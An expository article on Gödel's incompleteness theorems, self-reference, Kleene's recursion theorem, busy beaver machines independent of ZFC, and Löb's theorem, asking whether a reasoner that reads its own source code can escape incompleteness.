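# Gödel's incompleteness theorems and reasoning systems that reason about their own source code

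## Formal systems, programs and self-reference

Kurt Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems in 1931. The first is that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical sentence neither proved nor disproved. The second is that such a system cannot prove the standard sentence that expresses its own consistency. Gödel proved the theorems for one system, a variant of the one in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. After Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined mechanical procedures precisely in 1936, logicians could state the theorems for every system whose proofs a machine can check.

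Gödel's proof already contains a great deal of self-inspection, which matters for whether a program can escape the limits he found by reading its own source code. People who follow the proof look at a formal system from outside and, if they take the system to be consistent, can tell that a certain sentence is true although the system does not prove it. A program might seem able to do the same for itself, because its source code is a finite text that determines everything it will do, and the program can read that text.

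### Systems and the programs that list their theorems

A formal system, or theory, T has a language, axioms and inference rules, and a program must be able to check whether any given text is a proof in T. A proof is a list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A theorem is the last line of a proof. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) gives the checker in a few lines of pseudocode. The checker goes through the text line by line, accepts it as a proof of a given sentence if every line is an axiom or follows from the lines above and the last line is that sentence, and otherwise rejects it.

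The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has a sign 0, a stroke ′ for "the next number after", the signs +, × and =, and the ordinary apparatus of logic. The number 1 is 0′, the number 2 is 0′′, and so on. Seven axioms, which hold for all x and y, fix how these signs behave:

```
x′ ≠ 0
if x′ = y′ then x = y
x = 0, or x = z′ for some z
x + 0 = x
x + y′ = (x + y)′
x × 0 = 0
x × y′ = x + (x × y)
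```

These seven axioms alone make up Robinson arithmetic, which is so weak that it cannot even prove that x + y always equals y + x, as Oberhoff points out. PA adds induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and x′ has it whenever x does, then every number has it. Induction gives one axiom for each formula of the language, so there are infinitely many, but a program can easily check whether a sentence is one of them.

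A system T is consistent if it proves no contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so consistency can be defined in several equivalent ways. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic textbook, lists three: T never proves both a sentence and its negation, T does not prove a fixed absurdity (usually 0 = 1 in arithmetic), and T fails to prove at least one sentence. Soundness is a stronger condition, under which a system proves only sentences that are true of the natural numbers. A consistent system can be unsound. For example, a system whose only axiom is 0 + 0 = 0′ is consistent, because nothing else in it settles what + means, but the axiom is false of the natural numbers.

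T can also be described in terms of computable enumerability, which is more useful when the subject is programs. A set is computably enumerable if some program can list its members, perhaps for ever. This need not provide a way to recognise non-members. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, is the set of programs that eventually stop when given their own code number as input. A program can list them by running every program on its own code number, a few steps at a time, and printing each one that stops. If a program has not yet appeared on the list, that does not show whether it ever will. A version of Turing's argument about the halting problem shows that no other method can decide every case either.

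A program can list the theorems of a formal system. It goes through all possible texts in order of length, applies the proof checker to each, and prints the last line of every text that passes, so it eventually prints every theorem. Conversely, the output of any program that prints arithmetical sentences can serve as the axioms of a formal system. Each proof must note, beside every axiom it uses, the step at which the program printed it, so that a checker can rerun the program to that step and confirm that the axiom was printed. A formal system and a program that lists its theorems are therefore two ways to specify the same set of theorems.

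Gödel's theorems can apply to a reasoning program regardless of its inner design. The program may search, guess, draw diagrams or consult a copy of itself. If it outputs arithmetical sentences and never retracts them, those sentences and their logical consequences are the theorems of some formal system. Gödel's theorems apply to that system if it is consistent and includes enough arithmetic.

### Proofs as numbers

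PA is about numbers, and proofs are texts. Gödel joined the two by giving every text a code number, now called its Gödel number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through a small case. Give each symbol a number of its own: 1 for "0", 2 for the stroke, 5 for "=", and so on. The sentence 0 = 0 then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. To pack the sequence into a single number, use its entries as exponents of the successive primes:

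2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430.

Since every number factors into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the text from the code. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², so it encodes the sequence 1, 2, which stands for the expression 0′. A proof is a sequence of sentences, so it gets a number too. Encodings that don't use primes also work, as long as a program can convert text to numbers and back. Oberhoff thinks the prime scheme is no longer useful and prefers to read each text as a number in base k, where k is the size of the alphabet, much as a computer stores text.

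With the coding in place, "this text is a proof of that sentence" becomes a relation between two numbers, and it is computable because a program can check proofs. Gödel spelled this out in a chain of 46 definitions. The harder step is to show that arithmetic can represent every computable relation. For each such relation, there is a formula built from 0, ′, +, × and logical symbols that the system proves for every group of numbers in the relation and refutes for every group outside it. Even Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction axioms, is strong enough for this.

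So there is an arithmetical formula Prf_T(x, y) that expresses "x codes a proof in T of the sentence with code y". From it come two sentences that everything later depends on:

- Prov_T(φ) is the sentence "some number x codes a proof of φ in T".
- Con(T) is the sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T".

Prov_T(φ) and Con(T) are both sentences about addition and multiplication, though enormously long ones. If φ has a proof, a search will find it, and T can then verify it and so prove Prov_T(φ). If φ has no proof, T can confirm for each number separately that it does not code a proof of φ, but that gives no general way to prove this for all numbers at once. Con(T) is also a statement about all numbers. Logicians call it a Π1 sentence, meaning one of the form "every natural number passes a certain mechanical check".

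Prov_T(φ) means that some number codes a proof of φ in T, but what counts as a number depends on the structure in which the formula is interpreted. The intended structure for PA, called the standard model, contains only the natural numbers, each of which can be reached from 0 in finitely many steps. Other structures satisfy the same axioms. To find one, add to PA a new name c and the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on for every natural number. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these axioms, and any finitely many of them are true if c names a large enough natural number, so the extended system is consistent. By Gödel's completeness theorem, an earlier result, every consistent system holds in some structure. PA therefore has a nonstandard model, which contains the natural numbers and also a nonstandard number c larger than all of them. In such a model Prov_T(φ) may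 hold although T has no proof of φ, because the number that codes the "proof" is nonstandard and corresponds to no text that anyone could write out. The completeness theorem also implies that T proves exactly the sentences that are true in all its models. A sentence that T leaves undecided is therefore true in some models and false in others, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* uses this to show that every system to which the first theorem applies has nonstandard models.

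### A sentence about its own code

Arithmetic can now describe proofs in T. A sentence of arithmetic can also refer to itself, by describing how to build that sentence. It cannot contain the numeral for its own code, because the numeral for n consists of 0 and n strokes, and in the usual coding schemes any text containing that numeral has a code larger than n.

The diagonal lemma states that this always works. Let T contain Robinson arithmetic, let F(x) be any formula with one free variable, and write ⌜D⌝ for the numeral of the code of D. Then there is a sentence D such that

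T proves D ↔ F(⌜D⌝).

For every property F that the language can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that its own code has F. The proof below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma*.

1. Consider the operation that takes the code of a formula A(x) and a number n, puts the numeral for n in place of x, and returns the code of the result. A program can do this, so some formula S(a, n, y) expresses in T that y is the result of applying the operation to a and n.
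2. Let B(x) be the formula "there is a y such that F(y) and S(x, x, y)". In words: take the formula with code x, put x itself into it, and the result has property F.
3. B(x) is a formula like any other, so it has a code. Call it k.
4. Let D be the sentence B(k), that is, B with the numeral for k in place of x.
5. Now ask which number the recipe inside D describes. It takes the formula with code k, which is B(x), and puts k into it. The result is B(k), which is D. So the y in question is the code of D.
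6. That was a finite computation, and T can prove its outcome: S(k, k, y) holds when y is ⌜D⌝ and for no other y. Hence T proves that D is equivalent to "there is a y such that F(y) and y = ⌜D⌝", which is just F(⌜D⌝).

The self-reference in D causes trouble only for certain choices of F. If F is "is an even number", D is equivalent to the claim that its own code is even, and a computation in T of the code's last digit settles whether that is true. If F is "has no proof in T", the lemma yields the Gödel sentence used to prove the first theorem.

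The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly warns against relying on the common paraphrase of D as "I have property F". The lemma gives an equivalence that T can prove, so the two sides must have the same truth value, but it does not make them the same sentence or give them the same meaning. The later proofs use only the equivalence. Gödel never stated the lemma separately. *Proof of the Diagonal Lemma in Logic* (2020) recounts that readers extracted it from his argument once they had understood it, and found that it was probably the trickiest part.

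### Programs that have their own text

Programmers know the same construction as a puzzle: write a program that reads no input and prints its own source code. Such a program goes by the name of a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Here is one in Python, from the University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program with a gap in it, the %r. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The \n becomes a line break and the doubled percent sign becomes a single one, so the output is exactly the two lines above. The template corresponds to B(x) in the diagonal lemma, and filling it with its own quotation corresponds to putting k into B. Another set of course notes, also titled *Recursion Theorem*, gives an English version from Douglas Hofstadter's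 *Gödel, Escher, Bach*: "Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation.

A quine only prints its text. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can do anything else with it as well. Let f(p, x) be any computable task that takes a program text p and an input x. The task might be to count the letters of p, or to search for a proof that p never prints 0 = 1. Kleene's recursion theorem states that there is a program z which, on every input x, does exactly what f does with z's own text:

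z(x) = f(z, x).

The proof is barely longer than the statement. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, notes that it took up the last two lines of a section in a short paper, and that when students asked how he had found it Kleene answered, perhaps as a joke, that he had just "fiddled around". It needs one tool. Given a program e with two inputs, a simple text-editing routine can write a fixed value t into it as the first input. Call the resulting one-input program fix(e, t), so that fix(e, t)(x) = e(t, x). Now let e be a program that, on inputs t and x, computes f(fix(t, t), x), and let z be fix(e, e). Then

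z(x) = fix(e, e)(x) = e(e, x) = f(fix(e, e), x) = f(z, x).

Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, says informally that a program can have access to its own code. The program gets this access by ordinary computation. As the University of South Carolina's *Self Reference* explains for Turing machines, no machine starts with its own description on its tape. It first computes the description, as a quine does, and then carries on with the rest of its task.

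Kleene's recursion theorem and the diagonal lemma are mathematically connected as well as similar. Moschovakis uses the recursion theorem to derive a slightly weaker version of the lemma, which gives only that T proves D exactly when T proves F(⌜D⌝). This version is strong enough for the first incompleteness theorem. Oberhoff gets the full lemma by running a program on the formula that represents that same program in T.

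### Why access to the code is not enough

A special instruction that returns a reasoner's own source code does not let it prove more than an ordinary program could. Let f(p, x) describe what the reasoner does on input x when the instruction returns the text p. By Kleene's recursion theorem, some ordinary program z, without the instruction, does on every input x exactly what f does when p is z's own text. Any program that uses the instruction can therefore be rewritten as an ordinary program that can use its own code, so the instruction is only a convenience. The sentences the reasoner outputs still form a computably enumerable set, so they come from a formal system. If that system is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, Gödel's theorems apply to it.

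Access to its own source code cannot by itself let a system escape incompleteness, because Gödel's proof relies on that access. Gödel first had to show that the system can describe its own proof checker, which is in effect its source code. Oberhoff calls this step equipping PA with "introspection". Gödel needed this description to build the sentence that the system leaves undecided. Systems too weak to describe themselves in this way can be complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, which Mojżesz Presburger studied in 1929, is complete, which means it decides every sentence in its language. It also has no formula that could serve as Prf_T for a system like PA.

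A reasoning system can read all of its source code, which is finite, and learn what it will do at each step. Reading the code does not by itself establish what the system will never produce. Con(T) is the claim that no proof the code could ever generate ends in a contradiction, and the system cannot check infinitely many proofs one by one.

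## The first incompleteness theorem

The theorem has three hypotheses:

1. T is consistent.
2. A program can check whether a given text is a proof in T, which in practice means that it can recognise T's axioms.
3. T contains enough arithmetic, and the seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic are enough.

If all three hold, some sentence is undecided in T: T proves neither the sentence nor its negation.

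The third hypothesis also covers theories that are not about numbers. The language of set theory has no signs for + and ×, but set theorists can define the natural numbers as particular sets and translate the axioms of arithmetic into theorems about those sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the theorem requires only such a translation, and that the logic of T need not be classical.

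Gödel's own proof used a stronger assumption than consistency for half of the argument, and J. Barkley Rosser removed it five years later.

### The Gödel sentence

Apply the diagonal lemma to the property "has no proof in T". The result is a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of T, for which

T proves G ↔ ¬Prov_T(G).

Suppose T proves G. Then some number codes the proof, and T proves this by computation, so T proves Prov_T(G). Since T also proves that G is equivalent to ¬Prov_T(G), it proves ¬Prov_T(G), so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G.

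The equivalence above follows from the axioms of Robinson arithmetic alone. These axioms are true of the natural numbers, so G is true if and only if no number codes a proof of G in T. As shown above, no number does, so G is true.

Suppose that T proves ¬G. By the equivalence, T also proves "some number codes a proof of G". If T is consistent, G has no proof, and T proves for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2, ... that it does not code one. These results do not contradict each other, because they can all hold in a nonstandard model, where a nonstandard number codes the "proof" of G.

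To exclude this case, the proof needs the assumption that T is 1-consistent, which means that T never proves a false sentence of the form "some number passes a certain mechanical check". Gödel assumed a slightly stronger condition called ω-consistency, which means that, for any formula A, T never proves "some number has property A" while also refuting A for each individual number.

Some consistent theories fail this test. One example is PA with ¬G added as an axiom, where G is the Gödel sentence of PA. This theory is consistent because PA does not prove G, but it proves the false statement that G has a proof in PA. It also refutes its own Gödel sentence. PA proves that if G has a proof in PA, then PA is inconsistent, so the new theory proves that PA is inconsistent. It therefore also proves its own inconsistency, and hence that every sentence has a proof in it, including its own Gödel sentence.

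### Rosser's sentence

In 1936 Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency is enough. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R that T proves equivalent to the following:

for every number that codes a proof of R, some smaller number codes a proof of ¬R.

Suppose T is consistent and proves R, and let n be the code of the proof. Then no number below n codes a proof of ¬R, and this is provable in T by checking those numbers one at a time. T therefore proves that n codes a proof of R and that no smaller number codes a proof of ¬R. This contradicts the condition equivalent to R, so T also proves ¬R, which contradicts the assumption that T is consistent.

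Suppose instead that T proves ¬R, and let m be the code of that proof. If T is consistent, no number from 0 to m codes a proof of R, and T can again prove this by checking each one. Any code of a proof of R would therefore be larger than m, so m would be the smaller number that the condition requires. T thus proves the condition, and hence R, so it is again inconsistent.

The checks stop at n or m, so T has to rule out only finitely many candidates one by one. T must also prove that every number is smaller than m, equal to m or larger than m, and that the numbers up to m are just 0, 1, 2, ..., m. Oberhoff shows that Robinson arithmetic proves both facts for each particular m, so T does not need PA's induction axioms.

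### The same theorem from the halting problem

Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program p, whether p eventually halts. Incompleteness follows from this without any Gödel sentence. The sentence "p halts" is arithmetical, because it amounts to "some number codes a complete run of p". Suppose that T satisfies the second and third hypotheses, is 1-consistent, and leaves no sentence undecided. Then a program would solve the halting problem if, given p, it listed the theorems of T until it reached "p halts" or "p never halts" and gave that as its answer.

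The search must find a proof of one of the two sentences, because T is assumed to decide every sentence. The answer it gives is also correct. If p halts, T can verify the run, so a consistent T never proves that p runs forever. If p never halts, a 1-consistent T does not prove the false sentence "p halts". The search would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so T must leave some sentence of this form undecided.

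This proof depends on the difference between listing a set and deciding membership in it. A program can list all the programs that halt. If another program could list all those that never halt, we could decide whether any program p halts by running both listing programs and waiting for p to appear on one of the lists. A complete and 1-consistent T would provide the second list.

The argument shows that there is a program whose behaviour T cannot settle, but does not produce one, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a machine M that lists the theorems of T and stops if it finds the theorem "M never stops". If M stopped, T would prove both that M never stops and, by verifying the run, that it does. This is impossible if T is consistent, so M never stops, and T does not prove that it never stops.

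M corresponds to Gödel's sentence, and a small change to M gives a program N that corresponds to Rosser's. N searches the proofs of T for one that proves or refutes the sentence "N prints 1". It prints 0 and stops if it finds a proof, and prints 1 and stops if it finds a refutation. In both cases T can prove what N printed, which contradicts what T had already proved. So if T is consistent, N searches forever, and T neither proves nor refutes "N prints 1". The sentence is false, since N never prints anything. In *Incompleteness ex machina*, Aaronson (2018) introduced an earlier essay by Oberhoff that proves both Gödel's and Rosser's theorems directly in terms of programs like these.

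N uses its own source code to look for a prediction of its output, and then does the opposite.

### A machine that set theory cannot settle

M and N depend on the choice of T, but even strong theories cannot decide whether every program halts. The standard foundation of modern mathematics is ZFC, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, constructed an explicit machine that ZFC cannot prove to run for ever, if ZFC is consistent.

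A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. It is always in one of finitely many states, and a table specifies what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, given its current state and the symbol under its head. Yedidia and Aaronson's machine, Z, has 7,910 states and two symbols, and starts on a blank tape. Its full description takes 157,819 bits, or about 20 kilobytes.

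The obvious design for such a machine is to list the theorems of ZFC and halt on reaching 0 = 1. It would run forever if and only if ZFC is consistent, and by the second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Yedidia and Aaronson expected this design to need a huge number of states, because the machine would have to manipulate logical formulas. They instead used a statement about graphs from Harvey Friedman, which implies that ZFC is consistent. Z searches for a counterexample to this statement. If ZFC proved that Z never halts, it would prove its own consistency.

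Z presumably runs for ever, but that is also an assumption. It holds if a certain theory stronger than ZFC is consistent. If Z runs for ever and ZFC is 1-consistent, ZFC does not prove that Z halts either, so the question is undecided in ZFC.

Searching directly for a contradiction in set theory turned out to require fewer states than using Friedman's statement. Stefan O'Rear built a machine that does this and reduced it to 748 states in the same year. In letters to the computer scientist William Gasarch, Ligocki and House discuss the later machines, which all descend from O'Rear's as far as House knows. O'Rear's machine and several later ones search for a contradiction in a weaker theory that lacks the axioms of choice and regularity. The weaker theory is consistent exactly when ZFC is, because a routine translation turns any proof of a contradiction in ZFC into a proof of a contradiction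 in the weaker theory.

The smallest machine now known has 215 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page kept by enthusiasts, credits it to Vladimir Reshetnikov and dates it to 21 October 2026. The previous record had stood at 432 states since August 2025, until four new machines appeared within eleven days:

| States | Date | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
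| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The newest and smallest of these machines are better supported than most of the older ones. The last three in the table come with files for Rocq, a program that checks proofs, and AI systems helped write all three files. The 7,910-state machine depends on a result of Friedman's that, according to BusyBeaverWiki, has no published proof. Ligocki wrote that small bugs could have slipped into the machines down to 432 states, and that he knew of nobody who had tried to verify them formally.

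The table for the 215-state machine has 430 entries, and anyone can use it to work out by hand what the machine does next. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state, two-symbol machine takes before halting, among those that halt when started on a blank tape. If the 215-state machine is still running after BB(215) steps, it will never halt. So if ZFC could prove the value of BB(215), it could also prove that the machine runs for ever, and therefore that ZFC is consistent. ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so in that case it cannot prove the value of BB(215) either.

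*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) settles the behaviour of every five-state machine with a proof that can be carried out in ZFC. The smallest n for which ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(n) is between 6 and 215. Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20, and that the corresponding n for PA is at most 10.

It can also be hard to determine whether a small machine halts, even when nobody has shown that a particular theory leaves the question undecided. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* mentions a 25-state machine that halts exactly if the conjecture is false. Nobody has proved the conjecture or shown that it is undecided in PA or ZFC.

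### Theories that lack a hypothesis

Each of the three hypotheses is necessary, since some complete theory satisfies the other two.

Presburger's arithmetic of addition is consistent and has checkable axioms, but it lacks multiplication. Every set of natural numbers definable in its language eventually repeats with a fixed period, as the even numbers do. The square numbers never settle into such a pattern, so no formula using only addition can define multiplication, and the theory cannot describe its own proofs. Thoralf Skolem showed in 1930 that multiplication of the positive integers without addition also gives a complete theory.

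Alfred Tarski proved in 1948 that the theory of the real numbers is complete, which is more surprising because the theory has both addition and multiplication. His method removes phrases such as "there is an x" one at a time. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" is true for real numbers b and c exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0, which does not mention x. Removing all such phrases turns any sentence into comparisons between particular numbers, such as 0 < 1, which the axioms prove or disprove.

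Gödel's theorem does not apply to the theory of the real numbers because its variables range over all real numbers and no formula picks out the natural numbers. Tarski's method reduces any formula about x to a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. A polynomial that is not identically zero has only finitely many roots, so the numbers that satisfy the formula form a finite collection of intervals and isolated points. The natural numbers are infinitely many isolated points, so no formula can define them. The theory therefore cannot express "some natural number codes a proof", even though it can express addition and multiplication.

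The theorem fails without the second hypothesis. The theory whose axioms are all the arithmetical sentences true of the natural numbers is consistent, contains Robinson arithmetic and is complete, since every sentence is either true or false. But no program can recognise or list its axioms. Such a list would include "p never halts" for every program p that never halts, which would again solve the halting problem. A reasoner that used this theory would never meet an undecided sentence, but it would have no mechanical way to check whether a proof step was legitimate.

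An inconsistent theory is complete because it proves every sentence. If T proves both A and ¬A, then for any sentence B it proves "A or B" from A, and then B from "A or B" and ¬A. Its theorems include 0 = 1, so a proof in T is no reason to believe a sentence.

### What "undecided" does not imply

The first theorem is about provability in a given system. People often take it to show that some truths are beyond all proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a misunderstanding. Any sentence that T does not prove is provable in another system, if only one that takes the sentence as an axiom. There are also better reasons to accept such a sentence. For example, ZFC proves that PA is consistent, and from this it proves the Gödel sentence of PA. The Gödel sentence of ZFC is harder to prove, because a proof must use methods that go beyond the axioms mathematicians ordinarily accept.

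If a Π1 sentence is undecided in PA, then it is true. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and PA could refute the conjecture by checking that number in a finite computation. A proof that PA leaves the conjecture undecided would therefore also prove the conjecture.

An undecided sentence is also different from an algorithmically undecidable problem. The halting problem is undecidable because no single program answers it correctly for all machines. For the single machine Z, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" gives the right answer. If ZFC is 1-consistent and Z never halts, ZFC cannot prove which one does.

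Adding G to T as a new axiom does not make the theory complete, though people often think it does. The enlarged theory, T₁, proves G, and if T is 1-consistent then T₁ is consistent, since T does not prove ¬G. T₁ still contains Robinson arithmetic, and its proof checker needs only one extra line to recognise the new axiom. All three hypotheses therefore hold for T₁, so it has its own Gödel sentence G₁, equivalent to the unprovability of G₁ in T₁. This is a new sentence, because G concerns only proofs in T. Adding G₁ gives a theory T₂ with a Gödel sentence G₂, and so on.

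In a comment on his 2018 post, Aaronson remarks that anyone can let a computer add unproved sentences as axioms, but that no algorithm can infallibly choose which ones to add. Checking that the new axioms are consistent with the old ones is not enough, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. If ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent with the added axiom that ZFC is inconsistent, but the resulting theory proves that a certain machine halts when it actually runs for ever. If a program instead keeps adding Gödel sentences by a fixed rule, without end, everything it proves still belongs to a single formal system. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that the program will never prove.

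## The second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem

The second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, T does not prove Con(T), the sentence that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. The argument that G has no proof in T used only the consistency of T and some elementary facts about proofs. Those facts are arithmetical, so T may be able to prove them. Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that the proof of the second theorem consists mainly in formalising that argument inside T, which gives a T-proof of Con(T) → G. A proof of Con(T) in T would then yield a proof of G in T, which is impossible if T is consistent.

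Gödel only sketched the proof of the second incompleteness theorem in 1931 and promised the details in a sequel, which never appeared. According to Oberhoff, the first rigorous proof was published in 1939, in a textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays that Bernays mostly wrote.

The standard proofs need more than Robinson arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the minimum at about primitive recursive arithmetic, a system between Robinson arithmetic and PA that allows induction only for formulas without "for all" or "there is". A version of the theorem exists for Robinson arithmetic, but logicians disagree about whether the sentence it shows to be unprovable expresses consistency in so weak a system. Below, T contains all of PA.

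### What T must prove about its own proofs

The formalised argument needs three facts about Prov_T, which logicians call the derivability conditions. For all sentences φ and ψ:

- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves Prov_T(φ).
- **D2.** T proves Prov_T(φ → ψ) → (Prov_T(φ) → Prov_T(ψ)).
- **D3.** T proves Prov_T(φ) → Prov_T(Prov_T(φ)).

The proof of the first theorem already used D1: T can confirm any actual proof by computation.

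D2 requires T to prove that its theorems are closed under modus ponens. Joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ. T can prove this if it can prove that any two texts can be joined.

D3 requires T to prove D1 about itself, which is much harder than verifying D1. We verify D1 by taking an actual proof and checking its code. D3 is a single implication inside T that must cover every number that might code a proof of φ, including the nonstandard ones in nonstandard models. T therefore needs a general proof, by induction, that its own proof-checking formula works correctly. *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates that this takes about a dozen tedious pages and, like most textbooks, omits them. Salehi (2017), in *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness*, notes that all existing proofs of D3 use the more general result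 that T proves σ → Prov_T(σ) for every sentence σ of the form "some number passes a certain mechanical check". D3 is the special case where σ is Prov_T(φ).

Oberhoff points out that the formula x = x also satisfies all three conditions, though it does not express provability. If we used it in place of Prov_T, every sentence would count as provable, and T would refute the corresponding "consistency" sentence. Other formulas hold of exactly the theorems of a consistent T but violate one of the conditions, and T can prove some consistency sentences built from them.

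### The proof

We write □φ for Prov_T(φ) and ⊥ for 0 = 1, so Con(T) is ¬□⊥. T proves that ⊥ is false, so ¬φ and φ → ⊥ are equivalent in T. Every line below is a theorem of T.

```
1.  G ↔ ¬□G               diagonal lemma
2.  G → (□G → ⊥)          from 1
3.  □(G → (□G → ⊥))       from 2 by D1
4.  □G → □(□G → ⊥)        from 3 by D2
5.  □G → (□□G → □⊥)       from 4 by D2
6.  □G → □□G              D3
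7.  □G → □⊥               from 5 and 6
8.  ¬□⊥ → ¬□G             from 7
9.  ¬□⊥ → G               from 8 and 1
```

In line 7, T proves the first half of the first theorem, that T is inconsistent if G has a proof. Line 9 is Con(T) → G. If T proved Con(T), it would therefore also prove G, and by the first theorem T would be inconsistent.

The converse of line 9 is easier to prove. A contradiction implies everything, so T proves ⊥ → G, and D1 and D2 turn this into □⊥ → □G. Hence ¬□G implies ¬□⊥, and T proves that G and Con(T) are equivalent.

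The same reasoning works with any sentence φ in place of G. T proves ¬Prov_T(φ) → Con(T), because an inconsistent system proves every sentence. So if T is consistent, it never proves that any sentence is unprovable in T. For example, PA refutes 2 + 2 = 5 in a few lines, but if PA is consistent, it does not prove that 2 + 2 = 5 is unprovable in PA. A system based on T that must label some sentences "unprovable in T" therefore needs a basis other than a proof in T.

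Since T proves that G and Con(T) are equivalent, a 1-consistent T leaves Con(T) undecided, as it does G.

Textbooks tend to skip D3, so it helps that several people have checked the whole argument by computer. Popescu and Traytel (2021), in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, removed the assumption of soundness from Paulson's earlier proof of the second theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle. Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem*, had the language model Claude write a proof in another proof assistant, Agda, and supervised without writing any code himself. His T is a weak system without quantifiers. In Agda, the theorem is a function that always terminates and turns any proof of Con(T) into a proof of 0 = 1.

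### A proof that uses short programs

Coquand's function follows a proof that Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz published in 2010, which starts from a theorem by Gregory Chaitin. The function does not use the Gödel sentence.

For a fixed length L, a number is complex if no program of length L or less prints it. Chaitin showed in 1974 that, once L is large enough, a consistent T cannot prove that any specific number is complex. The proof uses a program that searches the proofs of T for one that ends in "x is complex", for any number x, and then prints x. The program has to contain L, but writing L down takes few digits, so for large L the program is shorter than L. If it found such a proof, it would print x, so x would not be complex. T could verify this by retracing the run, so T would be inconsistent. For programs in Python, *The Unprovability of Consistency* states that an L well under 10,000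 is large enough.

Let N be the number of programs of length L or less. Each program prints at most one number, so at least one of the N + 1 numbers from 0 to N is complex, and T can prove that. Suppose exactly one is complex. Then each of the others is printed by a program of length L or less, and T can prove this from the finite record of that program's run. T would then prove that the remaining number is complex, which Chaitin's theorem rules out if T is consistent.

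This reasoning can be formalized in T, so if T proves Con(T), it also proves that at least two of the numbers are complex. Repeating the argument gives at least three, then four, and eventually T proves that all N + 1 numbers are complex, including 0. By Chaitin's theorem, T is then inconsistent.

Kritchman and Raz modelled their argument on the surprise examination, a puzzle in which pupils rule out, one day at a time, every day on which a teacher could hold an unexpected test. Coquand finds their argument closer to the paradox of the heap, in which removing a single grain never seems to make a difference. Each step in the argument is a valid derivation in T and uses Con(T) once.

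### Löb's theorem

The Gödel sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H for which T proves H ↔ □H. Such a sentence could apparently be true and provable, or false and unprovable, without any contradiction. Löb showed in 1955 that T always proves H, and he got this from a more general theorem:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

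The proof of Löb's theorem resembles Curry's paradox. Let φ be any sentence, and let C be the sentence "if C is true, then φ". Suppose C is true. Then what C states holds, and since C is true, φ follows. This shows that if C is true, then φ, which is C itself. So C is true, and therefore φ. This argument would prove any sentence, so the assumption that a language can contain its own word "true" in this way must be wrong. Löb's proof instead uses provability in T, which T can express. The provability of φ does not by itself yield φ, so the proof uses the assumption □φ → φ for that step.

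Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to the property "if x has a proof in T, then φ" gives a sentence C. Every line is again a theorem of T.

```
1.   C ↔ (□C → φ)          diagonal lemma
2.   C → (□C → φ)          from 1
3.   □(C → (□C → φ))       from 2 by D1
4.   □C → □(□C → φ)        from 3 by D2
5.   □C → (□□C → □φ)       from 4 by D2
6.   □C → □□C              D3
7.   □C → □φ               from 5 and 6
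8.   □φ → φ                assumption
9.   □C → φ                from 7 and 8
10.  C                     from 1 and 9
11.  □C                    from 10 by D1
12.  φ                     from 9 and 11
```

The first seven lines are the same as in the earlier proof, with φ in place of ⊥, a parallel that Salehi also draws. The second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is 0 = 1. If T proves Con(T), which is ¬□⊥, then it proves □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥.

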